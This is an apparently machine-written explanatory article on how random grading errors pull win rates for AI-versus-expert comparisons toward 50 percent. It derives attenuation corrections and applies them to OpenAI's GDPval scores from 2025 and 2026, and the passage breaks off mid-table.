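# How grader noise pulls AI-versus-expert win rates toward parity

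## Why random grading errors move a win rate toward 50 percent

To test whether an AI system can do professional work, researchers often give the same assignment to the AI and a human expert, then ask a third person from the same occupation which piece of work is better. The share of comparisons that the AI wins has become a common headline figure for AI progress in office work. The leading example is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which uses tasks from 44 occupations.

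Graders make mistakes, and even mistakes that favour neither side move the win rate toward 50 percent. An AI that is worse than the professional then looks closer than it is, and a better one looks less far ahead.

Suppose a hospital wants a two-page memo for ward staff that summarizes a month of incident reports. An AI writes one memo and an experienced nurse manager writes another. Each memo is a deliverable, the finished work that a grader will judge. A second nurse manager reads the request, the incident reports and both memos, labeled only A and B, and picks the better memo. Evaluators call this blinded pairwise grading because the grader doesn't know who wrote each memo and compares the two directly instead of scoring each alone.

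If graders compare the AI's deliverable with the human's on 100 tasks and pick the AI's 38 times, the AI's win rate is 38 percent. Some evaluations also allow ties and report a win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders judge the AI's deliverable to be as good as or better than the human's. Parity means that the AI's and the human's deliverables are equally likely to be the better one. People usually read a 50 percent win rate as parity.

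### Noise and systematic bias

The nurse manager may pick the worse memo because, for example, she skims a table, misremembers a hospital rule, or is tired. If such mistakes are as likely to hurt the AI as the human, they are grader noise, which is random variation in verdicts that favours neither side.

Systematic bias is a tendency to favour one side for reasons other than quality. A grader who dislikes AI writing and can spot it will mark it down even when it is better. Blinding only partly prevents this. Patwardhan and colleagues concede that experts may have guessed where some deliverables came from, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Hiring more graders of the same kind does not remove the bias, because they share it.

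### The formula

Let w be the share of tasks on which the AI's deliverable is truly better, and let p be the win rate the evaluators observe. The flip rate, e, is the probability that a grader picks the worse deliverable. Suppose there are no ties and e is the same on every task.

The AI then collects wins from two sources. On a share w of the tasks it deserves to win, and the grader gets this right with probability 1 − e. On the remaining share, 1 − w, the human deserves to win, but the grader hands the AI the win by mistake with probability e. Adding the two gives

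p = w(1 − e) + (1 − w)e = e + (1 − 2e)w

and taking ½ from both sides gives

p − ½ = (1 − 2e)(w − ½).

Random grading errors multiply the win rate's distance from 50 percent by 1 − 2e, where e is the flip rate. With perfect graders, this factor is 1 and the win rate doesn't change. With a flip rate of 20 percent, the factor is 0.6. With a flip rate of 50 percent, it is zero, so the verdicts are random and every AI scores 50 percent regardless of its quality.

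Counting the errors makes the cause plainer. Take 100 tasks, an AI that is truly better on 30 of them, and graders who err 20 percent of the time (own arithmetic, with each error occurring exactly as often as expected):

| | Tasks | Grader picks the AI | Grader picks the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's deliverable is better | 30 | 24 | 6 (errors) |
| Human's deliverable is better | 70 | 14 (errors) | 56 |
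| Total | 100 | 38 | 62 |

If an AI deserves to win 30 of 100 comparisons and graders reverse 20 percent of verdicts at random, it will on average lose 6 deserved wins and gain 14 undeserved ones. Its measured win rate will therefore be 38 percent instead of 30. This happens even when graders don't favour the AI, because they have 70 chances to err in its favour and only 30 to err against it. The same AI would score 34 percent at a flip rate of 10 percent, and 42 percent at a flip rate of 30 percent.

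If the AI is instead better on 70 of the tasks, it keeps 56 of the wins it deserves and gains 6 from grading errors, so it scores 62 percent. Its lead over parity shrinks from 20 points to 12. The errors cancel out only when the AI is better on exactly half of the tasks, because 10 then go in each direction.

Research on automated grading, in which a language model is the judge, uses the same algebra. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) derive it in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*, with separate accuracy rates for the two kinds of comparison. Fiedler (2026) does the same in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* and points out that a raw win rate estimates how often the judge prefers an option, which generally differs from how often people do. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality by Youden's J, the sum of the two accuracy rates minus 1. When the two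 error rates are equal, J is the factor 1 − 2e.

### Why more verdicts leave the gap in place

Random grading errors generally do not cancel out, even in a large sample. They would if grading were like weighing a bag of flour many times on a scale that reads too high as often as too low. But a verdict has only two possible values, so an error can only turn a win the AI deserved into a loss, or a loss it deserved into a win. The direction of the error therefore depends on the correct verdict, and the average error is zero only at parity.

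Adding more tasks therefore narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. For the AI with a true win rate of 30 percent and an expected score of 38, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 28 to 48 percent with 100 tasks, from 35 to 41 with 1,000 and from 37 to 39 with 10,000 (own arithmetic, assuming one verdict per task, independent tasks and an observed rate of exactly 38 percent). Only the 100-task interval contains the true value. *Exposure variables in veterinary epidemiology* warns researchers who expect enormous datasets to cure measurement error that the result can be a very precise but biased estimate.

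Collecting several verdicts on each task helps if they are combined into one majority verdict and the graders err independently, because the majority verdict then has a lower flip rate than a single verdict. Counting each verdict separately in the win rate does not help, because each still has a 38 percent chance of going to the AI on a randomly chosen task.

### Spearman and Bross

Statisticians call this effect attenuation. Two noisy tests correlate less strongly than the abilities behind them. Charles Spearman published the classic treatment in 1904. He split an observed test score into a true score and an error, and showed how to correct a correlation for unreliable measurement (Revelle, 2014, *Charles Spearman*). His correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, where a test's reliability is its correlation with a repeat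 of itself. If two tests correlate at 0.42 and each has a reliability of 0.7, the corrected correlation is 0.6 (own arithmetic).

Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* covers the correction and its assumption that the errors are unrelated to the true values and to each other. It notes that "no mere increase in the number of observations can in any way lessen" the gap between observed and true correlation.

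Verdicts break that assumption, as the example of the scale shows, so a closer precedent for the win-rate formula is a 1954 paper on medical data by the statistician Irwin Bross. He studied what happens to the usual significance tests when some people are put in the wrong category, as in diagnosis, where a clinician may miss real cases of one disease and mistake other conditions for another. Evans, Guttman and colleagues, in *Bayesian Analysis of Binary Data Subject to Misclassification*, credit Bross with showing that observed proportions are in general biased and that correcting them requires both error rates. In one of their own examples, 12 percent of patients are sick, and doctors miss 5 percent of the sick and wrongly diagnose 20 percent of the healthy. Doctors would then diagnose 29 percent of patients as sick (own arithmetic), more than twice the true share, because there are far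 more healthy patients to misdiagnose than sick patients to miss.

Random grading errors also shrink the difference between two groups. *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (Gullen, Bearman and Johnson, 1968) gives the shrinking factor as 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, if those rates are the same in both groups. If two AI models face the same professionals and the same graders, and the flip rate is 20 percent, a true gap of 10 points between the models would appear as 6 (own arithmetic).

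Gullen and colleagues found this somewhat reassuring. If each error rate is below one half, the better group still comes out ahead, and misclassification never makes the difference look larger than it is, although sampling chance can. That is reasonable reassurance for an epidemiologist trying to show that a difference exists. But anyone who wants to show that an AI has reached parity is claiming that the difference is small, and noisy grading makes differences look smaller.

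### When the two error rates differ

Random grading errors move a win rate toward exactly 50 percent only if graders are as likely to deny the AI a deserved win as to give it an undeserved one. Suppose they deny it 30 percent of deserved wins but turn only 10 percent of deserved losses into wins. An AI that is better on half the tasks then scores 40 percent, one that is better on 70 percent scores 52, and one that is better on 30 percent scores 28 (own arithmetic). These scores are still closer together than the true rates, but the errors move them toward 25 percent. In general, the errors move a win rate toward h/(a + h), where a is the rate of errors against the AI and h the rate of errors in its favour.

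Prejudice against AI-sounding work could produce such a pattern, but so could fair grading if the AI's wins were narrow and its losses obvious. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), a paper on language models as judges, explains that a reversed verdict on a clearly unequal pair is strong evidence of error, while some disagreement on a close pair is unavoidable even among human annotators. A single flip rate averages over easy and hard comparisons. The basic formula still holds with that average if the tasks the AI wins are, on the whole, as hard to judge as the tasks it loses.

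The basic formula may well fail for a weak model. Patwardhan and colleagues report that Gemini and Grok frequently promised a deliverable but didn't provide one, and experts would probably rarely mistake a missing file for the better work. For a model with many such losses, noise would raise the win rate less than the formula predicts, and could even lower it.

A scorer can have high overall accuracy and still make more errors under some conditions than others. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, examined an automatic scorer that flagged unsupported claims in AI answers under six kinds of prompt. Its pooled F1 score, a common accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, was 0.916, but its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6 to 33.3 percent depending on the prompt. In a separate matched sample, the difference between two prompts was 9.3 points according to the scorer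 and 2.3 according to the reference rater. The reference rater was itself a language model, so 2.3 may not be the true difference, but the gap shows how much uneven errors can distort a comparison.

### Vote share and task share

Often neither of two pieces of professional work is truly better, though we have assumed so far that one memo is. One nurse manager wants the memo to open with the most serious incident, another wants it to open with the trend over the month, and both may have read everything carefully.

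A win rate can therefore estimate two quantities. Task share is the share of tasks on which the AI's deliverable is better by a stated standard, such as the majority opinion of all qualified experts. Vote share is the probability that a randomly chosen expert prefers the AI's deliverable on a randomly chosen task.

Go back to the 100 tasks, and suppose that on 30 of them 80 percent of all nurse managers would prefer the AI's memo, while on the other 70 tasks 80 percent would prefer the human's. The task share is 30 percent. The vote share is 38 percent, which is also what single verdicts show on average. As an estimate of task share the 38 is biased, and everything said above about noise applies to it. As an estimate of vote share it is right, because the disagreement among experts is part of what vote share measures. (A plain slip, such as opening the wrong file, is still an error if vote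 share is supposed to reflect considered preferences. One verdict per task cannot separate slips from differences in taste.)

Gao and colleagues come close to task share when they define the better text as the one an "average human expert" would prefer, and they acknowledge assuming that such an expert exists. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) shows a problem with using a single vote as the reference instead. Across 2,351 comparisons, three language-model judges all disagreed with the human vote 15.8 percent of the time, compared with the 3.5 percent expected if their disagreements had been independent. The judges may share a bias, or some users may have voted for the response most readers would consider worse, in which case every competent judge would disagree with them. The study's data cannot separate the two explanations.

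An AI can be above parity on one of the two quantities and below it on the other. Suppose an AI wins narrowly on 60 tasks out of 100, with 55 percent of experts preferring its work, and loses badly on the other 40, where only 10 percent do. Its task share is 60 percent and its vote share is 37 percent (own arithmetic). The vote share is the relevant figure for a client who will show each piece of work to one expert reviewer. Someone who wants to claim that the AI does better work on most tasks needs the task share, but collecting a single verdict per task will give a figure near 37 percent no matter how many tasks are graded.

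## What GDPval's 71 percent agreement implies about its 2025 results

Correcting for the pull toward 50 percent requires knowing how often graders err, which evaluators seldom measure. For GDPval, OpenAI had several experts grade the same deliverables and published how often they agreed. That agreement rate is enough to estimate a flip rate and, with some assumptions, what the 2025 scores would have been without grading errors.

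### How the experts graded

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* introduced GDPval in September 2025 to track how well AI does economically valuable work. OpenAI made 220 of the 1,320 tasks public, five for each of the 44 occupations, and the scores discussed here come from those 220. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable that a professional produced. The professionals took almost seven hours per task on average.

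Patwardhan and colleagues ran each AI three times on every task and had three experts from the task's occupation grade each result. That makes nine grades per task for each AI, or 1,980 in total per AI. The experts graded blind and explained each ranking in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate, at 47.6 percent. (The October 2025 version of the paper called this "just over half the tasks", which the later conference version by Patwardhan and colleagues corrects to just under half.) An appendix lists "win rates" for four OpenAI models: 39.0 percent for GPT-5, 35.2 for o3, 29.1 for o4-mini and 12.5 for GPT-4o.

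These four appendix win rates almost certainly count ties, as Claude's 47.6 does. The appendix defines the win rate as how often graders rate the AI's deliverable better than the human's, which would leave out ties. But TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives the values from OpenAI's headline chart as 47.6 for Claude, 38.8 for GPT-5, 34.1 for o3 and 12.4 for GPT-4o. Claude's figure includes ties, so the others in the chart presumably do too, and they differ from the appendix rates by at most 1.1 points.

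This reading also fits the purpose of the appendix, which is to estimate how often a professional would have to redo the AI's work. Work as good as the professional's own doesn't need redoing. It is still worth checking which rate a GDPval claim uses, because the public leaderboard reports wins and wins plus ties as separate metrics, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Counting every tie as a win for the AI also puts its rate above 50 percent when wins and losses are equal. The corrections below don't adjust for this and treat each rate as a plain win rate.

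### From agreement to a flip rate

Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict as 1 if the expert prefers the AI's deliverable, 0 if the expert prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. If H1 and H2 are the scores that two randomly chosen experts give the same deliverable, inter-grader agreement is

A = E[1 − |H1 − H2|]

where E stands for the average. Two experts with the same verdict count as full agreement, two with opposite verdicts as none, and a tie against a win or a loss as half. The average was 70.8 percent, which the paper rounds to 71. It covers 208 of the 220 tasks, because the same analysis tested an automated grader that could not reliably handle the other 12.

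Leave ties aside for a moment, and suppose again that every verdict has the same probability e of naming the worse deliverable. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability

A = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e).

Rearranging gives 1 − 2e = √(2A − 1), the factor by which errors shrink a win rate's distance from 50 percent. With A at 0.708, the factor is 0.645, so e is 17.8 percent (own arithmetic). On these assumptions, experts picked the worse deliverable more than one time in six, even after spending over an hour on a comparison.

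Ties change this only a little. If a coin toss turned every tie into a win or a loss, a tie against a win would become an agreement half of the time, which is the credit the formula already gives. The formula gives more credit than the coin toss only when both experts call a tie, giving full credit instead of half. If both experts called a tie in 4 percent of pairs, for example, the agreement rate to use would be 68.8 percent and the flip rate 19 percent (own arithmetic).

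The assumption that graders err independently matters more. If two experts overlook the same wrong total in a spreadsheet, they agree with each other and both look accurate. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* suggests that layout and visual design probably influenced graders, since AIs did much better on slides, spreadsheets and PDFs than on plain text. If polished formatting misled most experts in the same direction, the true error rate would be higher than 17.8 percent and could not be calculated from how often they agreed.

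With an estimate of e, the attenuation correction is the earlier formula in reverse:

w = ½ + (p − ½)/(1 − 2e)

where p is again the reported rate and w the true one. Claude's 47.6 percent becomes about 46 percent. GPT-5's 39.0 becomes about 33, which is a more serious change, because GPT-5 would then be better on a third of the tasks instead of two fifths. GPT-4o's 12.5 percent becomes −8 percent (own arithmetic).

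A negative share of tasks is impossible, so at least one assumption must be wrong. If graders reversed 17.8 percent of all verdicts, even an AI that deserved to lose every comparison would win 17.8 percent of them. GPT-4o won a smaller share than that, so the graders who judged it must have made fewer mistakes, or at least fewer in its favour.

### Why one flip rate does not fit every comparison

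Graders will rarely reverse a lopsided comparison, such as one where the AI left out a file, but they may well split on a close one.

GDPval contained both kinds. According to the conference version by Patwardhan and colleagues, experts faulted 7.8 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's deliverables and 6.0 percent of Grok 4's for omitting requested files, compared with less than 2 percent for Claude and GPT-5. Win rates also fell steadily as tasks got longer, and they varied widely between occupations.

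Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed most about the least capable AIs, and explain that the work of those AIs is easier to tell apart from a professional's. This also contradicts a constant flip rate, under which experts would agree equally often about every AI, because the formula for A doesn't include the AI's quality.

### A quality gap seen through noise

A more realistic calculation lets the flip rate depend on how close the comparison is. Suppose each task has a true quality gap, positive if the AI's deliverable is better and negative if the human's is. Across tasks, the gaps follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. A grader perceives the gap plus a normally distributed random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and prefers the AI's deliverable if the perceived gap is positive. The grader will then almost never pick the worse deliverable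 when the gap is huge, but will do so nearly half the time when it is tiny.

Write Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The AI is truly better on a share w = Φ(μ/τ) of the tasks. The graders' errors make the perceived gaps more spread out than the true ones, so the observed win rate is p = Φ(μ/√(τ² + σ²)). Let r = τ²/(τ² + σ²) be the part of the variation in perceived gaps that comes from real differences. Then

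w = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/√r).

The agreement rate, A, determines the remaining unknown, r, because r is also the correlation between two graders' perceptions of the same pairs. For an AI with a 50 percent win rate, A = ½ + arcsin(r)/π. If the 70.8 percent agreement holds for such an AI, r is 0.61 and its square root is 0.78.

GPT-5's 39.0 percent corresponds to 0.279 standard deviations below zero. Dividing by 0.78 gives 0.358, or a true share of 36 percent. GPT-4o's 12.5 percent is 1.150 standard deviations below zero, and the same division gives 1.475, or a true share of 7 percent (own arithmetic). The corrected share can't be negative, because Φ is never negative.

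But the 70.8 percent figure is an average over all the AIs in the study. Most of them scored well below 50 percent, and experts agreed more about the weak ones, so they must have agreed less than 70.8 percent of the time about an evenly matched AI. The calculation above uses 70.8 percent for an evenly matched AI, which makes graders look better than they were. Choosing r so that the predicted agreement averages 70.8 percent over the five AIs in the table below gives an r of 0.46, an agreement of only 65 percent at parity, and larger corrections.

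| AI | Reported rate | Constant flip rate | Quality gap, 70.8% agreement at parity | Quality gap, 70.8% agreement on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6 | 46 | 47 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0 | 33 | 36 | 34 |
| o3 | 35.2 | 27 | 31 | 29 |
| o4-mini | 29.1 | 18 | 24 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | −8 | 7 | 5 |

(All corrected values are own arithmetic, in percent. They assume no ties, no systematic bias and independent errors. The last column weights the five AIs equally and leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.)

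Claude's score barely changes because it was already close to 50 percent. The choice of calculation changes GPT-5's score by about 3 points, no more than the sampling uncertainty from 220 tasks. The weaker the AI, the more its estimated score depends on the assumptions about graders, and the estimates for o4-mini range from 18 to 24 percent.

Even the direction of the correction depends on the assumption that gaps form a single bell curve. Suppose a quarter of GPT-5's comparisons were clear losses that graders never reversed, and the other three quarters shared a single flip rate. For an overall win rate of 39.0 percent, graders would have had to prefer GPT-5 in 52 percent of those closer comparisons. Grader errors would have shrunk GPT-5's lead there, so its corrected overall win rate would be 41 percent, higher than the reported one (own arithmetic). The same win rate and agreement rate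 can therefore imply a correction in either direction, depending on which comparisons graders disagreed about.

Most of this uncertainty would disappear if OpenAI published the individual verdicts. Because three experts judged each deliverable, readers could count for each AI how many comparisons were unanimous and how many split two to one, which the average agreement rate does not show.

### Chance agreement

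It is tempting to read higher agreement as better grading. If experts agreed 85 percent of the time about GPT-4o and 68 percent of the time about Claude, one might conclude that the GPT-4o verdicts are more trustworthy. (These two figures are invented for illustration.)

However, two graders can agree often even if both ignore the deliverables. If each votes for GPT-4o at random 12.5 percent of the time, both will vote for it on 1.6 percent of tasks and against it on 76.6 percent, so they will agree by chance on 78 percent (own arithmetic). Chance agreement is 50 percent for an AI with a win rate of 50 percent, and 52 percent for GPT-5, whose win rate is 39.0 percent.

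This also explains why the constant-flip correction produced the impossible −8 percent for GPT-4o. The correction used an agreement of 70.8 percent, which is lower than random voting would produce. Graders would agree that rarely only if they tended to vote against each other.

In the quality-gap calculation, equally noisy graders agree 71 percent of the time about an AI at parity and 86 percent of the time about GPT-4o. Statisticians often use Cohen's kappa to correct for chance agreement. It divides the agreement above chance by the largest amount possible above chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa falls from 0.42 to 0.34 while raw agreement rises by 15 points, even though the graders are no better or worse (own arithmetic, with r at 0.61). Raw agreement rises because GPT-4o loses so often that graders would agree about it most of the time by chance.

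Patwardhan and colleagues did not use kappa or similar statistics, which correct for chance agreement, because they considered them less directly applicable to ordered scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. But versions for ordered categories exist, and without a correction for chance, 70.8 percent looks better than it is. Ignoring ties, chance agreement averages about 59 percent across the five AIs in the table, so the experts' agreement was about 12 points above chance, not the 21 that a 50 percent baseline would give.

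The automated grader also looks worse when measured against the same baseline. It agreed with human experts 65.7 percent of the time, which the paper describes as only 5 percent below the experts' agreement with each other. If the grader preferred each AI about as often as the experts did, its agreement with them was 7 points above chance, compared with 12 points for the experts' agreement with each other (own arithmetic).

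### Agreement depends on who is competing

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agreement changes with which systems are compared. The researchers hired five experts to rank long answers to computer science research questions, three answers at a time, from a pool of six AI systems. Two experts judged each comparison.

The experts agreed on 55.0 percent of pairs across all six systems, 73.1 percent of pairs from the systems ranked first and last, and 55.3 percent of pairs from the top two. The experts and instructions were the same each time. A report covering only the best and worst systems could accurately have put expert agreement at almost three quarters.

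These percentages aren't directly comparable with GDPval's, because Hwang and colleagues counted a tie against a preference as a full disagreement, while GDPval gives it half credit. They report that half credit would have raised their 55.0 percent to 82.9 percent, but it could have raised it to at most 77.5 percent, even if all the remaining 45 percent of pairs had been a tie against a preference (own arithmetic). They probably gave such pairs full credit to get 82.9 percent, in which case half credit would yield about 69 percent, close to GDPval's 71 percent.

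GDPval's 70.8 percent agreement rate applies only to the AIs OpenAI tested in 2025, so correcting a later AI's score would require measuring agreement again. If the later AI's work is closer in quality to the professionals', graders will face more close calls, and the 2025 flip rate would be too low even if the graders were just as careful.

### The re-review of GPT-5's losses

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI also checked some verdicts directly by asking other experts from the same occupations to rate GPT-5's deliverables in the comparisons it had lost. The experts could call each deliverable catastrophic, bad, or acceptable but worse than the human's, or they could disagree with the original grader and call it better.

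Graders called the model's work better in 23 percent of the ratings and bad or catastrophic in about 29 percent, including roughly 3 percent catastrophic. The remaining 48 percent or so rated it acceptable but worse.

At first sight, GDPval seems to have been unfair to GPT-5, which lost 61 percent of its comparisons. If 23 percent of those losses should have been wins, adding them to its score would raise it by 14 points, from 39 to 53 percent, putting GPT-5 past parity in 2025.

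But ordinary disagreement between graders would produce almost exactly this result. Suppose the original grader and the re-reviewer come from the same pool and it makes no difference which of them went first. With 70.8 percent agreement, they give opposite verdicts on 29.2 percent of comparisons. In half of these, or 14.6 percent of all comparisons, the original grader prefers the human's deliverable and the re-reviewer prefers GPT-5's. GPT-5 lost 61 percent of all comparisons, so the re-reviewer would reverse 14.6/61, or 24 percent, of its losses (own arithmetic). Patwardhan and colleagues remark that the 23 percent roughly corresponds to the agreement they had observed.

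The other half of the disagreements are among GPT-5's wins, which OpenAI did not send for re-review. Exchangeable graders would reverse 14.6 of every 39 wins, or 37 percent. This percentage is higher than for losses only because the same number of reversals falls on fewer comparisons. If OpenAI had re-reviewed everything, GPT-5 would have gained 14.6 points from its losses and lost 14.6 from its wins, leaving its win rate at 39 percent.

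Nor does a reversal show that the first grader was wrong, because the second grader errs too. Under the constant flip rate of 17.8 percent, which is crude but good enough for this purpose, 100 comparisons involving GPT-5 would work out as follows (own arithmetic):

| | Recorded losses | Recorded wins |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 61 | 39 |
| Original verdict wrong | 5.8 | 11.9 |
| Second grader disagrees | 14.6 | 14.6 |
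| … and is right to | 4.8 | 9.8 |
| … and is mistaken | 9.8 | 4.8 |

GPT-5 would have deserved to win only about one in ten of its recorded losses. A second grader would prefer its deliverable in almost one in four of them, and two thirds of those reversals would be new mistakes. Among its recorded wins, two thirds of the reversals would be correct. Re-reviewing only an AI's losses therefore inflates its score, and does so most when the AI is weak, because a weak AI deserves most of its losses.

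The match between 23 and 24 percent doesn't prove that the graders were exchangeable. The re-reviewers answered a different question. They had no option for a tie, and they could see from the fourth option, as the paper words it, that an earlier grader had preferred the human's work, which may have made some reluctant to object. Also, 70.8 percent is the average agreement for all AIs, not the figure for GPT-5. Still, the close match gives no sign of a problem, whereas a re-review figure of 5 or 50 percent would have.

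The re-review also helps estimate how many comparisons were lopsided. If 29 percent of GPT-5's losses were bad or catastrophic, those losses made up about 18 percent of all its comparisons. If graders never reverse such losses and share one flip rate on the rest, GPT-5's corrected share would be 37 percent, 2 points below the reported 39.0 (own arithmetic). This estimate is probably too high, because a deliverable that one expert calls bad might seem fine to another. But it is a reason to prefer the mild corrections for GPT-5 to the 33 percent that a constant flip rate gives.

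### Does disagreement between experts need correcting?

All of these corrections treat disagreement between graders as error. Many people who study human ratings would object that experts often disagree because they want different things, so correcting their verdicts discards information.

Hwang and colleagues give the objection some empirical support. They asked experts to rank the answers overall and to rate separate aspects of each one. One expert's rankings mostly followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another put more weight on whether sources supported the claims. Hwang and colleagues conclude that inconsistent verdicts often reflect different notions of quality "rather than random noise".

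Such differences could easily arise in GDPval. Claude was strongest at formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 at following instructions, so an expert's verdict could depend on which they cared about more.

In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) say that evaluators should score a system against one rater at a time and average the results, instead of scoring it against a majority vote. They make an exception for questions that have an objectively right answer and where a mistake does the same harm whether the case was obvious or borderline. For example, a missed tumour does the patient the same harm however hard the scan was to read. But accepting a deliverable that 90 percent of experts would reject is usually worse than accepting one that 55 percent would reject, and an average over individual raters reflects that difference. GDPval's scores are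 such an average, so by this rule they need no correction.

The agreement figure can't show whether the objection is right. Suppose GDPval's graders never made mistakes, but the profession split 82 to 18 on every task, with the majority sometimes preferring the AI's work and more often the human's. Two random experts would then agree about 71 percent of the time. They would agree just as often if every task had one right answer and graders missed it 18 percent of the time.

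But whether experts disagree because of mistakes or taste, GPT-5's vote share is 39 percent, and most experts would prefer its deliverable on 33 percent of tasks. The attenuation correction estimates that second figure, the task share, and it works equally well in both cases. The objection is about whether task share matters.

That depends on the claim. The paper's own estimate of time savings needs the uncorrected rate. It imagines a professional who lets GPT-5 try a task, reviews the result and redoes the work if it isn't satisfactory, and finds that this would be 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. The reviewing professional will have tastes and make slips just as the graders did, so the relevant number is how often such a person accepts the work. (The professional would not have a finished human version to compare it with, which is a separate problem.)

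Patwardhan and colleagues' headline finding, that AI deliverables "outperformed or matched expert humans' deliverables in just under half the tasks", is a claim about the share of tasks. Averaging individual votes pulls that share toward 50 percent even if no expert makes a mistake. For Claude, the difference is about a percentage point and the sentence remains true. The same sentence about GPT-5, with "two fifths" in place of "half", would be less accurate.

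The objection also goes too far if it means that all disagreement is legitimate. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish three sources of disagreement: genuine differences in how people interpret a task, lapses of attention, and being forced to pick one answer when several seem reasonable. Lapses distort even a vote share. GDPval's tie option probably reduced the effects of forced choice. OpenAI also paid and trained its experts and monitored how long they took, but their attention could still have lapsed in comparisons that take an hour and involve several files.

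In one follow-up study, Hwang and colleagues took 151 passages where an expert and an AI judge had disagreed about relevance, and asked the experts to look again. The experts insisted on their own answer only 15 to 17 percent of the time. Otherwise they switched to the AI's answer or called the difference subjective. Experts who had written the question themselves more often called it subjective, while experts in related areas more often switched. Some may have switched because the AI's stated reasons persuaded them, and judging passages is not the same as judging a finished deliverable. Still, experts evidently regard some of their disagreements as mistakes and others as matters of opinion.

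Another objection from Resnick and colleagues applies to any correction, even one for slips alone. Recovering a true score from imperfect raters requires an assumption about how errors are related, and they consider strong assumptions of this kind unwarranted. In their example, human labels are right 90 percent of the time and an automated classifier matches 90 percent of them. The classifier could be right about every item, or about only 80 percent if it shares all of the humans' mistakes. GDPval has the same weakness wherever graders share a mistake, as with the polished formatting above. This is a good reason not to quote 36 percent for GPT-5 as a measurement. I don't think it is a reason to quote 39.0 as a share of tasks, because that also requires an assumption, that a single expert always votes with the majority.

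OpenAI could measure how much of the disagreement comes from slips by having some experts repeat a comparison after a few weeks, when they no longer remember their verdict. Differences in taste between experts would not affect the result, because each expert's verdict would be compared only with their own earlier one. Patwardhan and colleagues report no such test. If experts repeated their own verdict 90 percent of the time, the slip rate would be about 5 percent, and GPT-5's vote share without slips would be about 38 percent. If they repeated it only 75 percent of the time, slips would account for most of the disagreement, and GPT-5's vote share without them would be about 34 percent (own arithmetic, assuming the same slip rate on every comparison).

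## GDPval after models passed 50 percent

In GDPval's first results, every AI scored below 50 percent, so random grading errors mostly raised their scores. By March 2026, OpenAI's models scored well above 50 percent, where the same errors make an AI's lead over professionals look smaller than it is.

### Scores since September 2025

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking beat or tied professionals in 70.9 percent of comparisons, and calls it the first OpenAI model to perform at or above a human expert level. Patwardhan and colleagues presented updated results at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, with several models above 50 percent and the best at roughly 74. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 83.0 percent for GPT-5.4, a score The Next Web (2026) also reported on 5 March. All of these are win-or-tie rates.

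OpenAI says "expert human judges" graded GPT-5.2. Experts presumably graded GPT-5.4 too, because OpenAI compares the two scores directly and said in 2025 that its automated grader wasn't reliable enough to replace experts. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a new agreement rate with any of these scores. The only available rate is still the 70.8 percent from 2025, when graders were judging weaker AIs.

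GPT-5.4's score may not be the latest on the original GDPval. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 announcement among the releases that still report GDPval or a derivative. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) omit GDPval.

OpenAI has since built a successor, GDPval v2, from longer projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the launch of GPT-6.2 to 17 November and describes GDPval v2 as internal. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, and that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 5.3 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol. Without starting scores, these gains don't show how far either model is from parity.

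GDPval-AA, another derivative, is easy to confuse with OpenAI's own results. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes 220 tasks on which a panel of judges compares the work of AI models in pairs. These comparisons produce Elo ratings, and the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The scale sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 points and rates the other models relative to it. According to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick objected that the judges are AIs and that it is unclear where a human would stand on the scale. Without a human rating, nobody can convert a model's rating into a win rate against professionals.

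Another reason not to mix expert scores with automated ones is that OpenAI's automated grader was built on GPT-5, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that it agreed with experts less when it judged capable OpenAI models. They connect this with other research showing that AI models often favour their own output.

### How large the lead would be without noise

With the 2025 flip rate of 17.8 percent and no ties, the attenuation correction turns an observed 74 percent into

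w = ½ + (0.74 − 0.5)/0.645 = 0.87.

The best model on the ICLR poster would then be better than the professional on 87 percent of tasks, and its lead over parity would be 37 points instead of 24. The correction is milder if graders make fewer mistakes on lopsided comparisons, as in the quality-gap calculation:

| AI | Reported rate | Constant flip rate | Quality gap, 70.8% agreement at parity | Quality gap, 70.8% agreement on average |
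|---|---|---|---|---|
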